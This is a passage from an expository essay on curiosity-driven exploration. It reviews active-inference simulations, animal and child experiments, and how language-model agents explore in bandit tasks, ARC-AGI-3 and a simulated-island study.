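Suppose the mouse can instead plan to go left if the cue points left and right if it points right. This plan is worth 5.76, while entering an arm straight away is worth 0. A mouse that cares only about cheese will therefore visit the cue first, and has a much stronger reason to do so than the lead of about 0.1 nats in the table. It only needs to look two steps ahead and work out how each possible observation would change its beliefs, as Hodson's agents did when foraging on their grid.

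A separate information term still matters when the benefit of information lies further ahead than the agent can plan. This maze has four moves and seven possible observations, so each step can multiply the number of possible futures by up to 28, which gives up to about 300 trillion after ten steps. A planner that looks only one step ahead can't calculate the cue's later benefit, and a reward for information makes up for that. This reward can also prepare an agent for tasks it hasn't been given yet.

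The two kinds of agent differ most clearly when information is useless. If the cue showed only whether it was raining outside, a planner seeking cheese would ignore it. An agent with the information term would still value it at up to 0.69 nats and would accept a slightly worse outcome to see it. Zentall and Stagner's pigeons behaved more like the second agent.

The formula adds the value of information to the value of food, so the amount of food at stake shouldn't change how much an animal wants information. But in 2015, Tommy Blanchard and colleagues found that monkeys preferred advance information about a gamble more strongly when the gamble was for more water. Schwartenbeck and colleagues could reproduce this result only by assuming that choices become less random as the stakes rise. That assumption is plausible, since animals probably pay more attention when more is at stake, but they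 added it to explain a result that was already known.

### The present state and how the world works

Schwartenbeck and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty and give each its own information term. In their example, someone who wonders whether there is milk in their tea is uncertain about the present state of the world, and can find out by looking into the cup. Someone who has never tried milky tea is uncertain about how the world works, in this case what milk does to the taste. They can find out only by drinking some, and what they learn will still be useful for the next cup.

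They tested the difference with simulated rats that chose 32 times between a safe arm of a maze, which had one food pellet, and a risky arm, which had either four pellets or none. Rats designed to learn how the maze worked tried the risky arm early and kept using it if it usually had food. Rats designed only to identify the present state always took the single pellet, because they had no hidden state left to discover and avoided outcomes they couldn't predict.

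The researchers then made the risky arm's odds change at random from trial to trial, so what a rat learned on one trial no longer helped on the next. They also added a cue that showed the current odds. The rats that wanted to identify the current state checked the cue on every trial and earned the most.

These simulations suggest a way to tell the two motives apart in real animals. Curiosity about how something works should fade as an animal learns, but checking should continue as long as the situation keeps changing. Schwartenbeck and colleagues think the behavior seen in experiments with advance signals, such as those with pigeons, looks more like checking.

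People use their eyes to check what is happening now. Donnarumma, Costantini and colleagues (2017), in *Action perception as hypothesis testing*, modelled an experiment in which people watched videos of an actor reaching for one of two objects, one big and one small. In half the videos the actor's hand took the right shape for the object on the way, and in the others it stayed a closed fist. People looked at the correct object significantly earlier when the hand was shaped to grasp it. The model treats each eye movement as a small experiment. The simulated gaze goes to the hand while the actor's target is uncertain, and to the target once it is clear. This fits the idea that people look where they expect to learn most, although a planner designed only to guess the object early might look in the same places.

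### Why not sit in a dark room?

Animals leave dark, silent places to eat, mate and look around. This seems to conflict with the idea that they act to reduce surprise, since nothing unexpected would happen if they stayed in a dark, silent room. In 2012, Karl Friston, who developed active inference, argued with Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark that what counts as surprising depends on the creature. For an animal whose model of itself includes being fed and active, starving in the dark would be very surprising.

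Suppose an animal will certainly go hungry if it stays in the room and has a 70% chance of finding food if it leaves. Its preferences are expressed as probabilities, 0.99 for "fed" and 0.01 for "hungry", so going hungry has a surprisal of −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. The expected surprisal is 4.6 nats if the animal stays and 1.4 if it leaves, so it leaves.

Surprise in the ordinary sense is how improbable an outcome is under the animal's own forecast. The animal correctly forecasts that it will go hungry in the room, so staying involves no surprise. Leaving involves 0.61 nats of surprise on average, because the animal can't be sure whether it will find food, so an animal that minimised this kind of surprise would stay and starve.

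The reply works only because it replaces forecasts with preferences. Tschantz and colleagues accept that such "beliefs" are false by definition to an outside observer, but argue that an animal makes them true by acting on them. If the model instead assigned a probability of 0.99 to being hungry, the same formula would predict that the animal stays in the room. The theory is therefore consistent with animals leaving dark rooms, but it explains this mostly through their preferences, which must have come from evolution or experience.

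The information term gives the animal another reason to move, since someone in an unfamiliar dark room will want to find the light switch. But that reason disappears once the room is familiar. Sajid's mouse without preferences had nothing left to do after reading the cue. In a large and changing world there is always more to learn, so this second reply is stronger there than in a small maze.

Preferences also stay fixed in the simulations by Sajid, Schwartenbeck and Tschantz. The agents explore to find food or to understand the maze. What they discover changes their beliefs but cannot weaken their preference for food.

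### When goal-seeking gets stuck

Tschantz and colleagues also tested a learner that pursues its goal without curiosity. Their simulated bacterium can run forward or tumble, which turns it in a random direction. It senses only whether a chemical gets stronger or weaker in the direction it faces, and it prefers stronger. At first, it doesn't know what running and tumbling do. To reach the source of the chemical, it should run when it faces the right way and tumble when it doesn't.

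In a test after 4,000 steps of learning, 36% of the bacteria that had pursued only their goal made no real progress towards the source. All the bacteria that had sought information made some progress, as did those that had acted at random. Letting them learn for 10,000 steps made no difference. One failed bacterium that the researchers examined expected tumbling to work better even when it was already facing the source, so it always tumbled and never found out what running would do.

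Tschantz and colleagues call this a *bad bootstrap*. The robot that gave up on its new lighter fell into the same kind of trap.

They then gave a bacterium with a faulty model the full formula, including the information term. It tumbled for about 900 steps. By then it had so little left to learn about tumbling that running became more attractive, and when it tried running, it found that running worked.

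The bacteria that sought only information avoided the trap and built more accurate models than the ones with both terms. But they took longer to learn how to reach the source, because they spent time on facts that didn't help them get there. The experiment is weaker evidence that exploration has to be directed. Random actions produced equally accurate models in this tiny world, and directed curiosity did much better only when the researchers tested a larger one.

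Tinker and colleagues varied curiosity in a simulated robot shaped like a small truck crane. It learned to follow commands made of a verb, a colour and an object, such as "push red pillar". The robot practised 60 of the 180 possible commands, and the researchers tested it on the other 120. It earned a reward for carrying out the command and, in some versions, a second reward based on how much each new observation changed its internal estimate of what was going on.

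After 60,000 rounds of training, the fully curious robots carried out 85.1% of the commands they had never practised, compared with 41% for those without curiosity. With twice as much training, the robots without curiosity reached 80.8%. Curiosity made learning about twice as fast, but Tinker and colleagues conclude that it isn't strictly necessary. One likely reason is that the robots' objective also rewarded varied movements, so even those without curiosity explored to some extent.

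The most curious version of the robot was also curious about a voice that named whatever it had just done, even if it had been asked to do something else. A robot that knocked over the wrong object could still learn the words for what it had done. This may help explain why curiosity was so useful for commands the robot hadn't practised, but it also means that the result depends on a teacher who names whatever the robot does.

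### Do people value information for its use?

The simulations show that several kinds of curiosity can work. Experiments can test which kinds people have. But people usually know most about the options they like, because they choose them most often, so when they try an unfamiliar option, it is hard to tell whether they wanted the information or expected less of the familiar one.

In 2014 Robert Wilson, Jonathan Cohen and colleagues got around this with their *Horizon task*. Players see two slot machines that pay between 1 and 100 points. The experimenters choose the first four plays, so that a player has either tried each machine twice or tried one three times and the other once. The player then gets either one free choice or six.

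Suppose machine A always pays 50 points, and machine B pays either 40 every time or 60 every time, with equal odds. If a player has one choice left, both machines are worth 50 on average, and learning about B is useless because the player has no later choice to apply it to. With six choices left, always choosing A brings 300 points. Trying B once brings 50 on average, and the player can then pick the better machine five times, for an average of 55 each time. The total averages 325, so the information about B is worth 25 points.

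As expected, people picked the less familiar machine more often on their first free choice when they had six choices than when they had one, and they also chose more randomly. This is evidence for the view that people value information for what they can do with it, and against the view that they give it a fixed bonus. A planner working over its own beliefs would behave the same way. Schwartenbeck and colleagues acknowledge that their version of active inference doesn't predict the effect, and suggest that future versions could discount information according to how long it will remain useful.

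Taken with the pigeons, this suggests that usefulness increases the appeal of information but isn't the only source of it.

### Ambiguous toys and predictable boxes

In 2007 Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz showed preschoolers (average age 57 months) a box with two levers and two pop-up toys. Some children saw both levers go down together and both toys appear, so they couldn't tell which lever worked which toy. Others saw the levers work separately. The experimenter then brought out a new box and left the child to play with either one.

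Children who had seen the levers work separately preferred the new box, while those who had seen them go down together spent more time with the old one and often found out what each lever did as they played. If the children had been drawn to novelty, both groups would have preferred the new box, so the result favours information gain. It also supports the conclusion that learners need uncertainty more than they need failed expectations, because the evidence about the old box hadn't contradicted what the children expected but had left more than one explanation open, as it did for the robot with the lamp and the extractor fan.

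In 2011 Claire Cook, Noah Goodman and Schulz found that preschoolers were more likely to test the beads in a joined pair one at a time if they had learned that only some beads could switch on a toy. Few did so when every bead had worked and there was little to find out. This looks more like a deliberate search for information than pressing levers separately does, because a child who bangs on levers for long enough will do that by chance.

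In a 2012 study, Celeste Kidd, Steven Piantadosi and Richard Aslin tested how 7- and 8-month-old infants choose what to watch. Objects appeared from boxes on a screen in sequences that ranged from very regular to very irregular. The researchers calculated how surprising each event would be to an ideal learner who had seen the same sequence. Infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising, and more likely to keep watching when it was moderately surprising.

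The infants tended to look away from both the most and the least predictable sequences, which doesn't fit a desire either to avoid surprise or to seek as much of it as possible. Learning progress does fit, because there is nothing left to learn from a very regular sequence and perhaps too little to gain from a very irregular one. But infants may also simply find complicated sequences tiring. Other studies in which infants stared at impossible events don't necessarily contradict this pattern, since a ball that passes through a wall is improbable but easy to follow.

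Adults show a similar pattern. In a 2009 study by Min Jeong Kang and colleagues, described in *Curiosity and Metacognition* (Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), people were least curious about the answer to a question when they had no idea what it was or were already very confident. George Loewenstein explained curiosity in 1994 as the feeling of a gap between what people know and what they want to know. On this account, someone with no idea of the answer may not feel that it is within reach.

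More recent work measures what infants could be learning from moment to moment. MindBlog's *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions* (2026) describes a study in which Poli and colleagues tested curiosity-driven exploration in 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months. They then built the same mechanisms into neural networks that chose which of 20 tasks to practise. Combined with limits modelled on the biology of the brain, these mechanisms were enough for the networks to develop a range of features found in real brains and behaviour. This makes it plausible that infant-like curiosity contributes to development, though the networks may have developed these features in a different way from brains.

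### Learning progress and the pull of noise

Alexandr Ten, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues tested learning progress more directly in 2021. Nearly 400 adults played four online games in which they guessed what imaginary monsters liked to eat. Three games had rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth had random answers, so there was nothing to learn. Everyone played each game 15 times and then had 250 more turns to play whichever games they liked. The researchers told only some players to prepare for a test.

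Ten and colleagues then compared mathematical models of how the players had chosen games. People used their success rate to avoid games that were too easy, but the models that fitted best also included learning progress. This favours the learning-progress account, although the players seem to have combined learning progress with success rate.

People are worse at avoiding noise in larger environments. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025), Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues had people search for rewards in an environment with a highly random region that held no reward, similar to the noisy television. People kept going back to that region. Novelty-seeking algorithms described their choices better than algorithms that sought information gain, which would have stopped returning. How long people persisted depended on how optimistic they were about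 finding a greater reward elsewhere.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The players in Ten's study could judge their progress from four running scores, while the people in the larger environment had to keep track of many places and the routes between them. It is much easier to count visits to a place than to estimate how much one is still learning there. People may use novelty as a substitute when progress is hard to measure, even though it sometimes draws them to things they can't learn from, such as a noisy television.

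Control over the world is another possible motive. In 2023 Franziska Brändle and colleagues studied players of *Little Alchemy*, a game in which people combine elements such as water and earth to make new ones. The players seemed to prefer combinations that would open up many further combinations, as an agent seeking empowerment would.

### Children, adults and agents in the same game

Most laboratory tasks offer only a few options, so they can't show how these motives work together. Lidayan, Du and colleagues compared people and AI agents in *Crafter*, a simpler game similar to Minecraft (*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, 2025). Players gather wood and stone, build tools, look for food and water, and fight off attackers. When a character dies, the player starts again in a new world.

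Twenty-four adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played a game for up to 20 minutes. They learned what the buttons did but had no assigned goal and saw no score. The researchers also trained several kinds of reinforcement-learning agent for a million steps each. One earned rewards for novelty at the edge of what it knew, one for reaching varied states, and one for staying alive and unlocking the game's achievements, such as making a pickaxe.

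Adults explored better than both kinds of curious agent on every measure. Children did worse than adults on all measures but one, the breadth of what they achieved. The agent rewarded for achievements did about as well as adults in average achievements per game, but its designers had set those achievements as its goal. The agents needed over 100 times as many steps as people to reach a similar level. Some of that gap comes from experience, because 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft before.

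The researchers then measured three things that players might have been seeking. Entropy is the variety of situations a player has been in. A player who divides their time equally among eight situations has an entropy of 3 bits. Empowerment is how much the player can influence what happens next. Information gain was based on a simple count of how often the player had tried an action in a particular situation, with the first try scoring 0.69 and the tenth 0.10.

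*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, *PNAS*, November 2026) reports that adults and children with higher entropy, empowerment and information gain made more progress, though in children the link was weaker for information gain than for the other two. In the preprint, entropy and empowerment were linked to progress but information gain was not, perhaps because a player can score highly on information gain by pressing every button in every situation, even though most presses do nothing.

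Entropy (variety) rose quickly and then levelled off in both people and agents, while empowerment (control) kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that seeking variety is more useful early on, when almost everything is new, and that seeking control is more useful later. This favours a mixture of motives over any single one.

There is less evidence about what people were seeking than about what they got. A player who builds a pickaxe can reach new situations and do more things, so progress in the game raises both entropy and empowerment, whatever the player wanted. The measurements also depend on which situations the researchers counted as the same. To show that people seek control, an experiment would have to let them choose between control and something else.

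What players said to themselves during the game gives a more direct hint. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who stated goals more often also unlocked more achievements, with a correlation of 0.8. Asking questions showed no such correlation. Lidayan and colleagues call this preliminary, and ten children is a very small sample. The players' talk does show them inventing goals in a game that gave them none. Many were ordinary subgoals, such as getting meat to stay alive. One player instead decided to "figure out what happens when i die", which put learning something ahead of staying alive in the game.

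## Do language-model agents explore?

Early language models explored badly even in very simple tasks. In 2024 Akshay Krishnamurthy, Aleksandrs Slivkins and colleagues gave several of them a bandit problem with five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%, and the model had 100 presses. Its weights stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the results in its input.

Greedy play can make a player abandon the best button permanently, even after trying each button once. The best button fails on its first press 40% of the time, and there is an 87% chance that at least one of the other four pays on its first press. If both happen, the best button has an average of 0 while the average of any button that paid stays above 0, so the player never presses the best button again. This happens to about 35% of greedy players who start this way, and others can abandon the best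 button later.

Many of the models stopped pressing the best button early on and never went back to it. Others spread their presses almost evenly without settling on one button. The only combination that worked well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a summary of how often it had pressed each button and the average result. Without the summary, GPT-4 had to tally a long list of results itself, and it explored poorly.

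In 2025 Thomas Schmied and colleagues called language models "greedy agents" after testing Google's small Gemma 2 models. They asked the models to work out upper confidence bounds before choosing an option. The reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but even when it was correct, the models mostly picked the option with the best results so far (58%) and seldom the one their own calculation recommended (21%). Reinforcement learning made the models explore more, so their greediness depended at least partly on training.

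A bandit problem gives the agent both its options and its goal. In 2026, Gaia Molinaro, Anne Collins and colleagues instead compared how people and models choose their own goals in an open-ended learning task. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur, which was trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept exploiting a single solution or performed poorly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. Newer models have since done much better at a harder kind of exploration.

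### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 handmade games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. At each step, the player gets a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. The player gets no explanation of the rules, the shapes, or how to win, and has to work these out by acting. At least two people without special training have solved each game.

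The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people needed when they first played the game. Under the rules published at launch, an agent that finishes level l in a actions, where the human baseline is h, gets

$$s_l = \min\!\left(1, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2, \qquad S = \frac{\sum_l l\, s_l}{\sum_l l}$$

where s is the score for the level, S is the score for the game, and an unfinished level counts as 0. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets only a quarter of the credit, and later levels count for more. In a game with seven levels, an agent that finishes only the first, in twice the baseline number of actions, scores 0.9%.

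A very low score can therefore hide some progress. The human baseline is also demanding. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. It adds that models are not told how they will be scored, so they have no indication that testing everything thoroughly loses points.

The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report that the best verified score rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the lead. ARC Prize verifies scores on "semi-private" games, separate from the 25 that anyone can play online.

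ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Both often identified what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had found by its sixth step that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never combined them to copy the picture in the corner. Both models also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions following the wrong rules.

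Some failures followed an early success. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough to finish despite this mistake. On the second level, which required pushing objects into matching shapes, Opus adapted its old theory instead of dropping it, and never recovered. This supports the first two steps of the argument about objectives, because nothing on the first level exposed the mistake. But the model still failed to learn when the second level did expose it.

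### How much was memory?

OpenAI found another reason for the low scores. The test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could still read a record of its moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also discarded the oldest part. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 42 full grids at most.

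OpenAI's researchers changed both settings by letting the model keep its reasoning and by replacing the deletion of old material with *compaction*, in which the model summarises a long record and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

Zeng and colleagues went further with *Schema*, a harness that has the model write the rules of each game as a computer program, check the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and plan its moves inside the program. With Schema, the same GPT-5.6 Sol, its weights unchanged, scored 95.35% on the public games, up from 13%. A combination of two Claude models scored 98.98%. These scores are somewhat higher because Zeng and colleagues gave the models a second attempt at games where they had scored below 80% and kept the better result.

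ARC Prize now publishes results for two harnesses. The *standard* one lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the *provider adapter* preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compacts long records. The September scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports the results the foundation released on December 4.

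| | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Many news stories compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. On the standard harness alone, the best score rose from 7.8% to 81.2% in five months, so the models also improved a great deal.

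More reasoning made up for some of the lost memory on the standard harness, where GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, effort made almost no difference, since a model that keeps its earlier conclusions doesn't have to derive them again before each move. According to TNW, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none".

Low scores on the standard harness, including the early failures, are therefore weak evidence that a model can't explore. An agent that forgets what its experiments showed will repeat them or act on a guess it has already ruled out, so it looks like a poor explorer even if it is good at choosing experiments. Similarly, in the 2024 bandit tests, GPT-4 explored well only if someone else kept the tally.

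GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, which leaves little room for aimless trial and error. ARC Prize also found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and tracked them in its own shorthand. But the scores don't show whether it explores well, because a player can finish quickly either by choosing good experiments or by guessing the rules correctly and needing few experiments. A test like Ostrovski's tandem design could help distinguish these explanations, with one agent playing and a second learning from the recording before it plays the later levels. If both did equally well, the advantage would come from interpreting evidence rather than choosing which evidence to collect.

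It is easier to see how an agent explores in smaller systems, because their designers describe the procedure. The system in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition while running on a single graphics card. It tries a few actions at a time to test a hypothesis about a game's rules, then records in files which rules it has confirmed and which hypotheses it has ruled out. Everything the agent discovers about a game is in its context and these files. Frieder didn't train the weights on the test games or add a learned policy for exploring.

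Several other successful systems keep the evidence outside the model. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the competition's paper track by letting a model use code to search a complete history of its observations and actions. In research reported by Strands Agents, a toolkit for building such systems, an agent kept its history in an external log and retrieved only the relevant parts. The agent used between a sixth and a quarter of the tokens that Schema and a similar harness needed for comparable scores.

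### Thirty hours on an island

An ARC-AGI-3 game has no stated goal, but it can be won, and the agent's task is to find out how. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave agents a world with nothing to win. The MIT researchers built a simulated island with raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and put 13 separate agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on identical copies for 30 hours each. The agents received text descriptions of the objects around them and could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw things.

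Every hour, the researchers cleared the agent's context and restored the island to its original state. The agent kept only its own files, including one for events and one for general knowledge. Whenever the agent stopped, the harness prompted it to continue.

The agents climbed, built towers, drew figures on the ground and invented sports. One mounted the ring on a platform as a basketball hoop. They also differed from one another more than the copies of each model did in Molinaro's study. Agent 12 spent most of its time laying out shapes such as a butterfly and a sailboat, while others went back repeatedly to beat their height records. Some did nothing for a while, replying with a single dot each time they were prompted to continue.

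The agents also ran experiments. One noticed that a block went unusually high if thrown during a jump, and suspected that the block inherited the thrower's speed. It predicted that a throw made while falling would go less far, tested this, and was right. Six agents discovered the jumping throw, which the researchers hadn't known their simulator allowed. Other conclusions were less sound. One agent decided that the ring flew farther than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, but the island has no aerodynamics and the agent had relied on measurements that weren't comparable.

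Cloos and colleagues then tested whether the agents had learned anything from this. They gave each agent one hour to reach a set goal and compared the results with those of 13 otherwise identical agents with empty memory files.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Most five-block towers by one agent | 16 | 6 |
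| Average number of objects put on the highest point | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Agents that failed to throw a block onto the highest point | 3 of 13 | more than half |

The two groups did about equally well on a fourth goal, building the tallest single tower. An inexperienced agent may be able to learn that skill within the hour.

Experience therefore helped, but it is less clear how much the agents gained from choosing their own activities, because no group spent 30 hours on exercises that the researchers had set. The agents that took the tests also started with an empty context and the same weights as the inexperienced ones, so they could draw on that experience only through their files.

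### Erasing a skill and keeping a mistake

The notes are plain text, so the researchers could remove one piece of knowledge and leave the rest. Agent 2 had written down that a hard enough impact from the rock creates new cubes. The island's twelve cubes are enough for only two towers of five. With its notes intact, Agent 2 built about six towers. When the researchers erased every mention of how the rock creates cubes, it built two, and its scores on the other three goals didn't change.

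The researchers erased the jumping throw from another agent's files. The agent then took 19 minutes to land a block on the highest point, up from 60 seconds. But it put more objects there than before, apparently because it went back to carrying them up and placing them, which is slower but more reliable. Each comparison used only five runs per goal, and the researchers chose which agents to edit, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. The results are still good evidence that the agents' skills were in the notes.

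Mistaken beliefs also persisted this way. Agent 7 had wrongly recorded that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them into position instead, which made it one of the worst tower builders. Its towers became significantly taller once the researchers erased the belief. Two experienced agents did worse at the tallest-tower goal than every agent with no experience.

Agent 7 had the same problem as the robot with the two lighters. It thought placing didn't work, so it had no reason to try it. Agent 12 never recorded the combination of jumping and moving that gets an agent onto a platform, and it never stood on one in its 30 hours or in the tests.

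The agents did correct some of their false beliefs. Agent 9 had noted as a fact that it couldn't place the rock. It later tried again from a greater height, succeeded, and used the rock as a step to reach the highest point on the island. The agents could correct their mistakes, but did so only if they happened to test what they already believed. Cloos and colleagues suggest letting agents share their notes, since different agents tend to hold different false beliefs.

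### Had someone told them to be curious?

The 13 agents had no task, but they had a file that described them as curious, easily bored, and interested in exploring and learning. We therefore can't tell from their activities what the model would do without encouragement. An agent that has read this description may experiment because a curious character would.

Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the file and with a shorter system prompt, and counted how many different activities they took up. This is a useful check on whether the agents would be active at all, but because both the file and the prompt changed, we can't attribute a difference to the description of curiosity alone. The tests of learning and the experiments with erased notes used only agents that had the description.

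The underlying model also mattered. The researchers had another language model rate each run for four signs of play, such as inventing rules and pretending that one thing is another. Opus 4.7's total score was about five times that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older Claude model, although both had the same file describing their character. The file alone wasn't enough to make an agent play much.

### Sampling or curiosity

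Amayuelas and colleagues accept that language-model agents explore in the sense of trying things and seeing what happens, but deny that the agents do so out of curiosity. Developers can make a trained model's outputs more random, have it search through many lines of reasoning, or add documents to its context. Amayuelas and colleagues hold that these methods change the inputs to a fixed model or how the software samples from it, without improving the agent's model of its environment.

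They illustrate the difference with two agents studying a new material. The first generates many varied hypotheses, tests them in no particular order and adds each failure to its context. The second keeps several rival hypotheses, works out what each one predicts for every possible experiment, and runs the experiment that would best tell them apart.

The second method can be far faster. Suppose there are eight equally likely hypotheses and every experiment has a yes-or-no result. An agent that always finds an experiment that splits the remaining hypotheses in half needs three experiments. An agent that checks the hypotheses one by one needs 4.4 on average. With a thousand hypotheses, the numbers are about 10 and 500.

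Amayuelas and colleagues set five conditions for curiosity, and propose a test for each of the first four.

1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions. Researchers can ask for a prediction before each action and score it against the result.
2. Its predictions improve during the episode because of what it observes. Its errors on new cases should fall by more than those of a control agent that didn't get the observations.
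3. It chooses actions for what it expects to learn. Given two actions that are about equally useful for the task, it should prefer the more informative one, and this preference should disappear if researchers remove the signal that rewards learning.
4. It retains the improvement once the observations have left its context. Its accuracy should survive a cleared context, but not the deletion of its stored notes as well.
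5. It decides for itself what to investigate. Only *open-ended* curiosity requires this.

Many systems that their developers call curious fail the first condition. Some reward a model for producing unusual text, which measures the variety of its output rather than its knowledge of the world. Others keep a memory of past failures or a library of skills, but don't choose actions to improve their predictions.

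The conditions don't require a change in weights. Amayuelas and colleagues' main example of success is *WorldLLM*, which Guillaume Levy, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues introduced in 2025. It keeps a set of hypotheses in ordinary English about how a simulated world responds. A language model revises them as results come in, and the agent chooses its actions only to help with that revision. Rewarding the agent for prediction error worked best. Rewarding it for learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate, a difficulty that also limited this approach in older systems. WorldLLM meets the first four conditions but not the fifth, because people specified what its hypotheses could be about.

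### Replies from context and tools

In-context learning seems to answer much of this criticism. An agent's predictions about its environment improve as its context fills with results, which some researchers interpret as a form of Bayesian inference. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that in-context learning can meet the first two conditions. They think it fails the third because nothing makes the agent seek situations where it expects its predictions to improve, and the fourth because the improvement is lost when the context is cleared.

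They also insist that the function stays fixed throughout, but a fixed function can explore if it responds in the right way to its history of successes and failures. Thompson sampling explores well, though its rule is the same after a thousand tries as it was at the start and only the history changes. Amayuelas and colleagues' own conditions allow for this, since an agent may keep its predictions in text, and the paper describes in-context learning as a borderline case. Their argument depends mostly on the third and fourth conditions.

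In 2026 Eric Elmoznino and colleagues trained a policy to choose the actions from which a frozen in-context learner would learn the most. The method worked only when the actions didn't change the environment, so it would cover a robot that looks into cupboards but not one that moves the cups.

Another reply is that today's agents do use tools, run commands and read the results. Amayuelas and colleagues answer that contact with an environment is necessary for curiosity but not sufficient. They cite a 2026 study by Leon Engländer and colleagues, which found that agents come across useful information in their environment and then fail to act on it. The study tested particular agents, though, and more recent ones may do better.

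Reinforcement learning does change a model's weights in response to results, but Amayuelas and colleagues object that it normally does so between episodes, too late to help an agent choose its next action. Reinforcement learning could still teach a model a general habit of exploring that the model then uses in context, as Lampinen's network used the habit it had learned from an expert.

### Which conditions do the agents meet?

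ARC-AGI-3 and the island study provide evidence on all five conditions, though neither used the proposed tests.

| Condition | ARC-AGI-3 | Island study |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the environment | Met by Schema, not scored for most agents | Met in some experiments |
| Improves from observation | Probably met | Probably met |
| Acts in order to learn | Untested | Untested |
| Retains the improvement | Met by agents that keep files | Met |
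| Chooses what to investigate | Unmet | Partly met |

Predictions are easiest to check in Schema, because its program specifies what each action should do, and the harness compares this with what happened. GPT-6 Astra's logical rules probably serve the same purpose, but its scores count actions, not correct predictions. On the island, the agent that tested a falling throw made a prediction and checked it. Nobody has measured how often such predictions were right across all 13 agents.

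On both tests, the agents must have learned something from what they observed. Without such learning, it is hard to see how an agent could finish nearly every level of unfamiliar games in so few actions. The island study comes closer to the proposed test because it includes a control group that did not receive the observations. However, it measured success at tasks, and a technique can help an agent build towers without improving its predictions in general.

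The evidence is strongest for retention. The researchers cleared the island agents' context every hour, and the inexperienced agents show how agents perform without the notes as well. This is almost exactly the fourth test, except that it measures task scores instead of predictive accuracy. Frieder's agent also keeps its confirmed rules when its context changes, but only within a game.

The third condition is the most important one for Amayuelas and colleagues' argument, and neither study settles it. An agent in an ARC-AGI-3 game may test an action only because it needs to learn the rules to win. The simulated mouse that cared only about cheese would visit the cue for the same reason, if it could plan two steps ahead. Under the proposed test, that mouse would not count as curious, because it has no separate reward for learning that could be removed. This hardly matters for the argument about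 objectives, because an agent that seeks information only for its usefulness can still discover that its expectations are wrong.

Agents on the island had nothing to win, so their experiments are better evidence of acting to learn. But they might have been trying to set a height record or acting out the character described in their file. To find out, researchers could offer an agent two equally easy activities, one with a known result and one with an unknown result, and vary only whether the file describes the agent as curious.

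ARC-AGI-3 doesn't meet the fifth condition, because the designers of each game decide what counts as winning and the agent has to infer it. The island agents had more freedom because they chose what to build and which questions to ask, although people supplied the world and the instruction to explore. Amayuelas and colleagues give only partial credit to a system that picks its own research questions within data that people gave it, and the island agents would also get partial credit by that standard.

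The agents could also change the standards they had set for themselves. Agent 10 had recorded a "50-cycle juggling marathon" as an achievement. When it later checked the timing, it found that the catches came too quickly for the cube to have left its hands. It cancelled the record, adopted a stricter definition of a catch, and tried again.

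## Can a trained network go beyond the patterns in its data?

Agent 10 tightened its definition of a juggling catch. People often tighten definitions in this way, and the agent's model had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so a critic could say that the agent was only filling in a familiar pattern. The last step of the argument about objectives relies on this criticism, because it concerns systems that only interpolate. But calling a network an interpolator can mean at least three different things, and the evidence differs for each.

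### Inside the range of the examples

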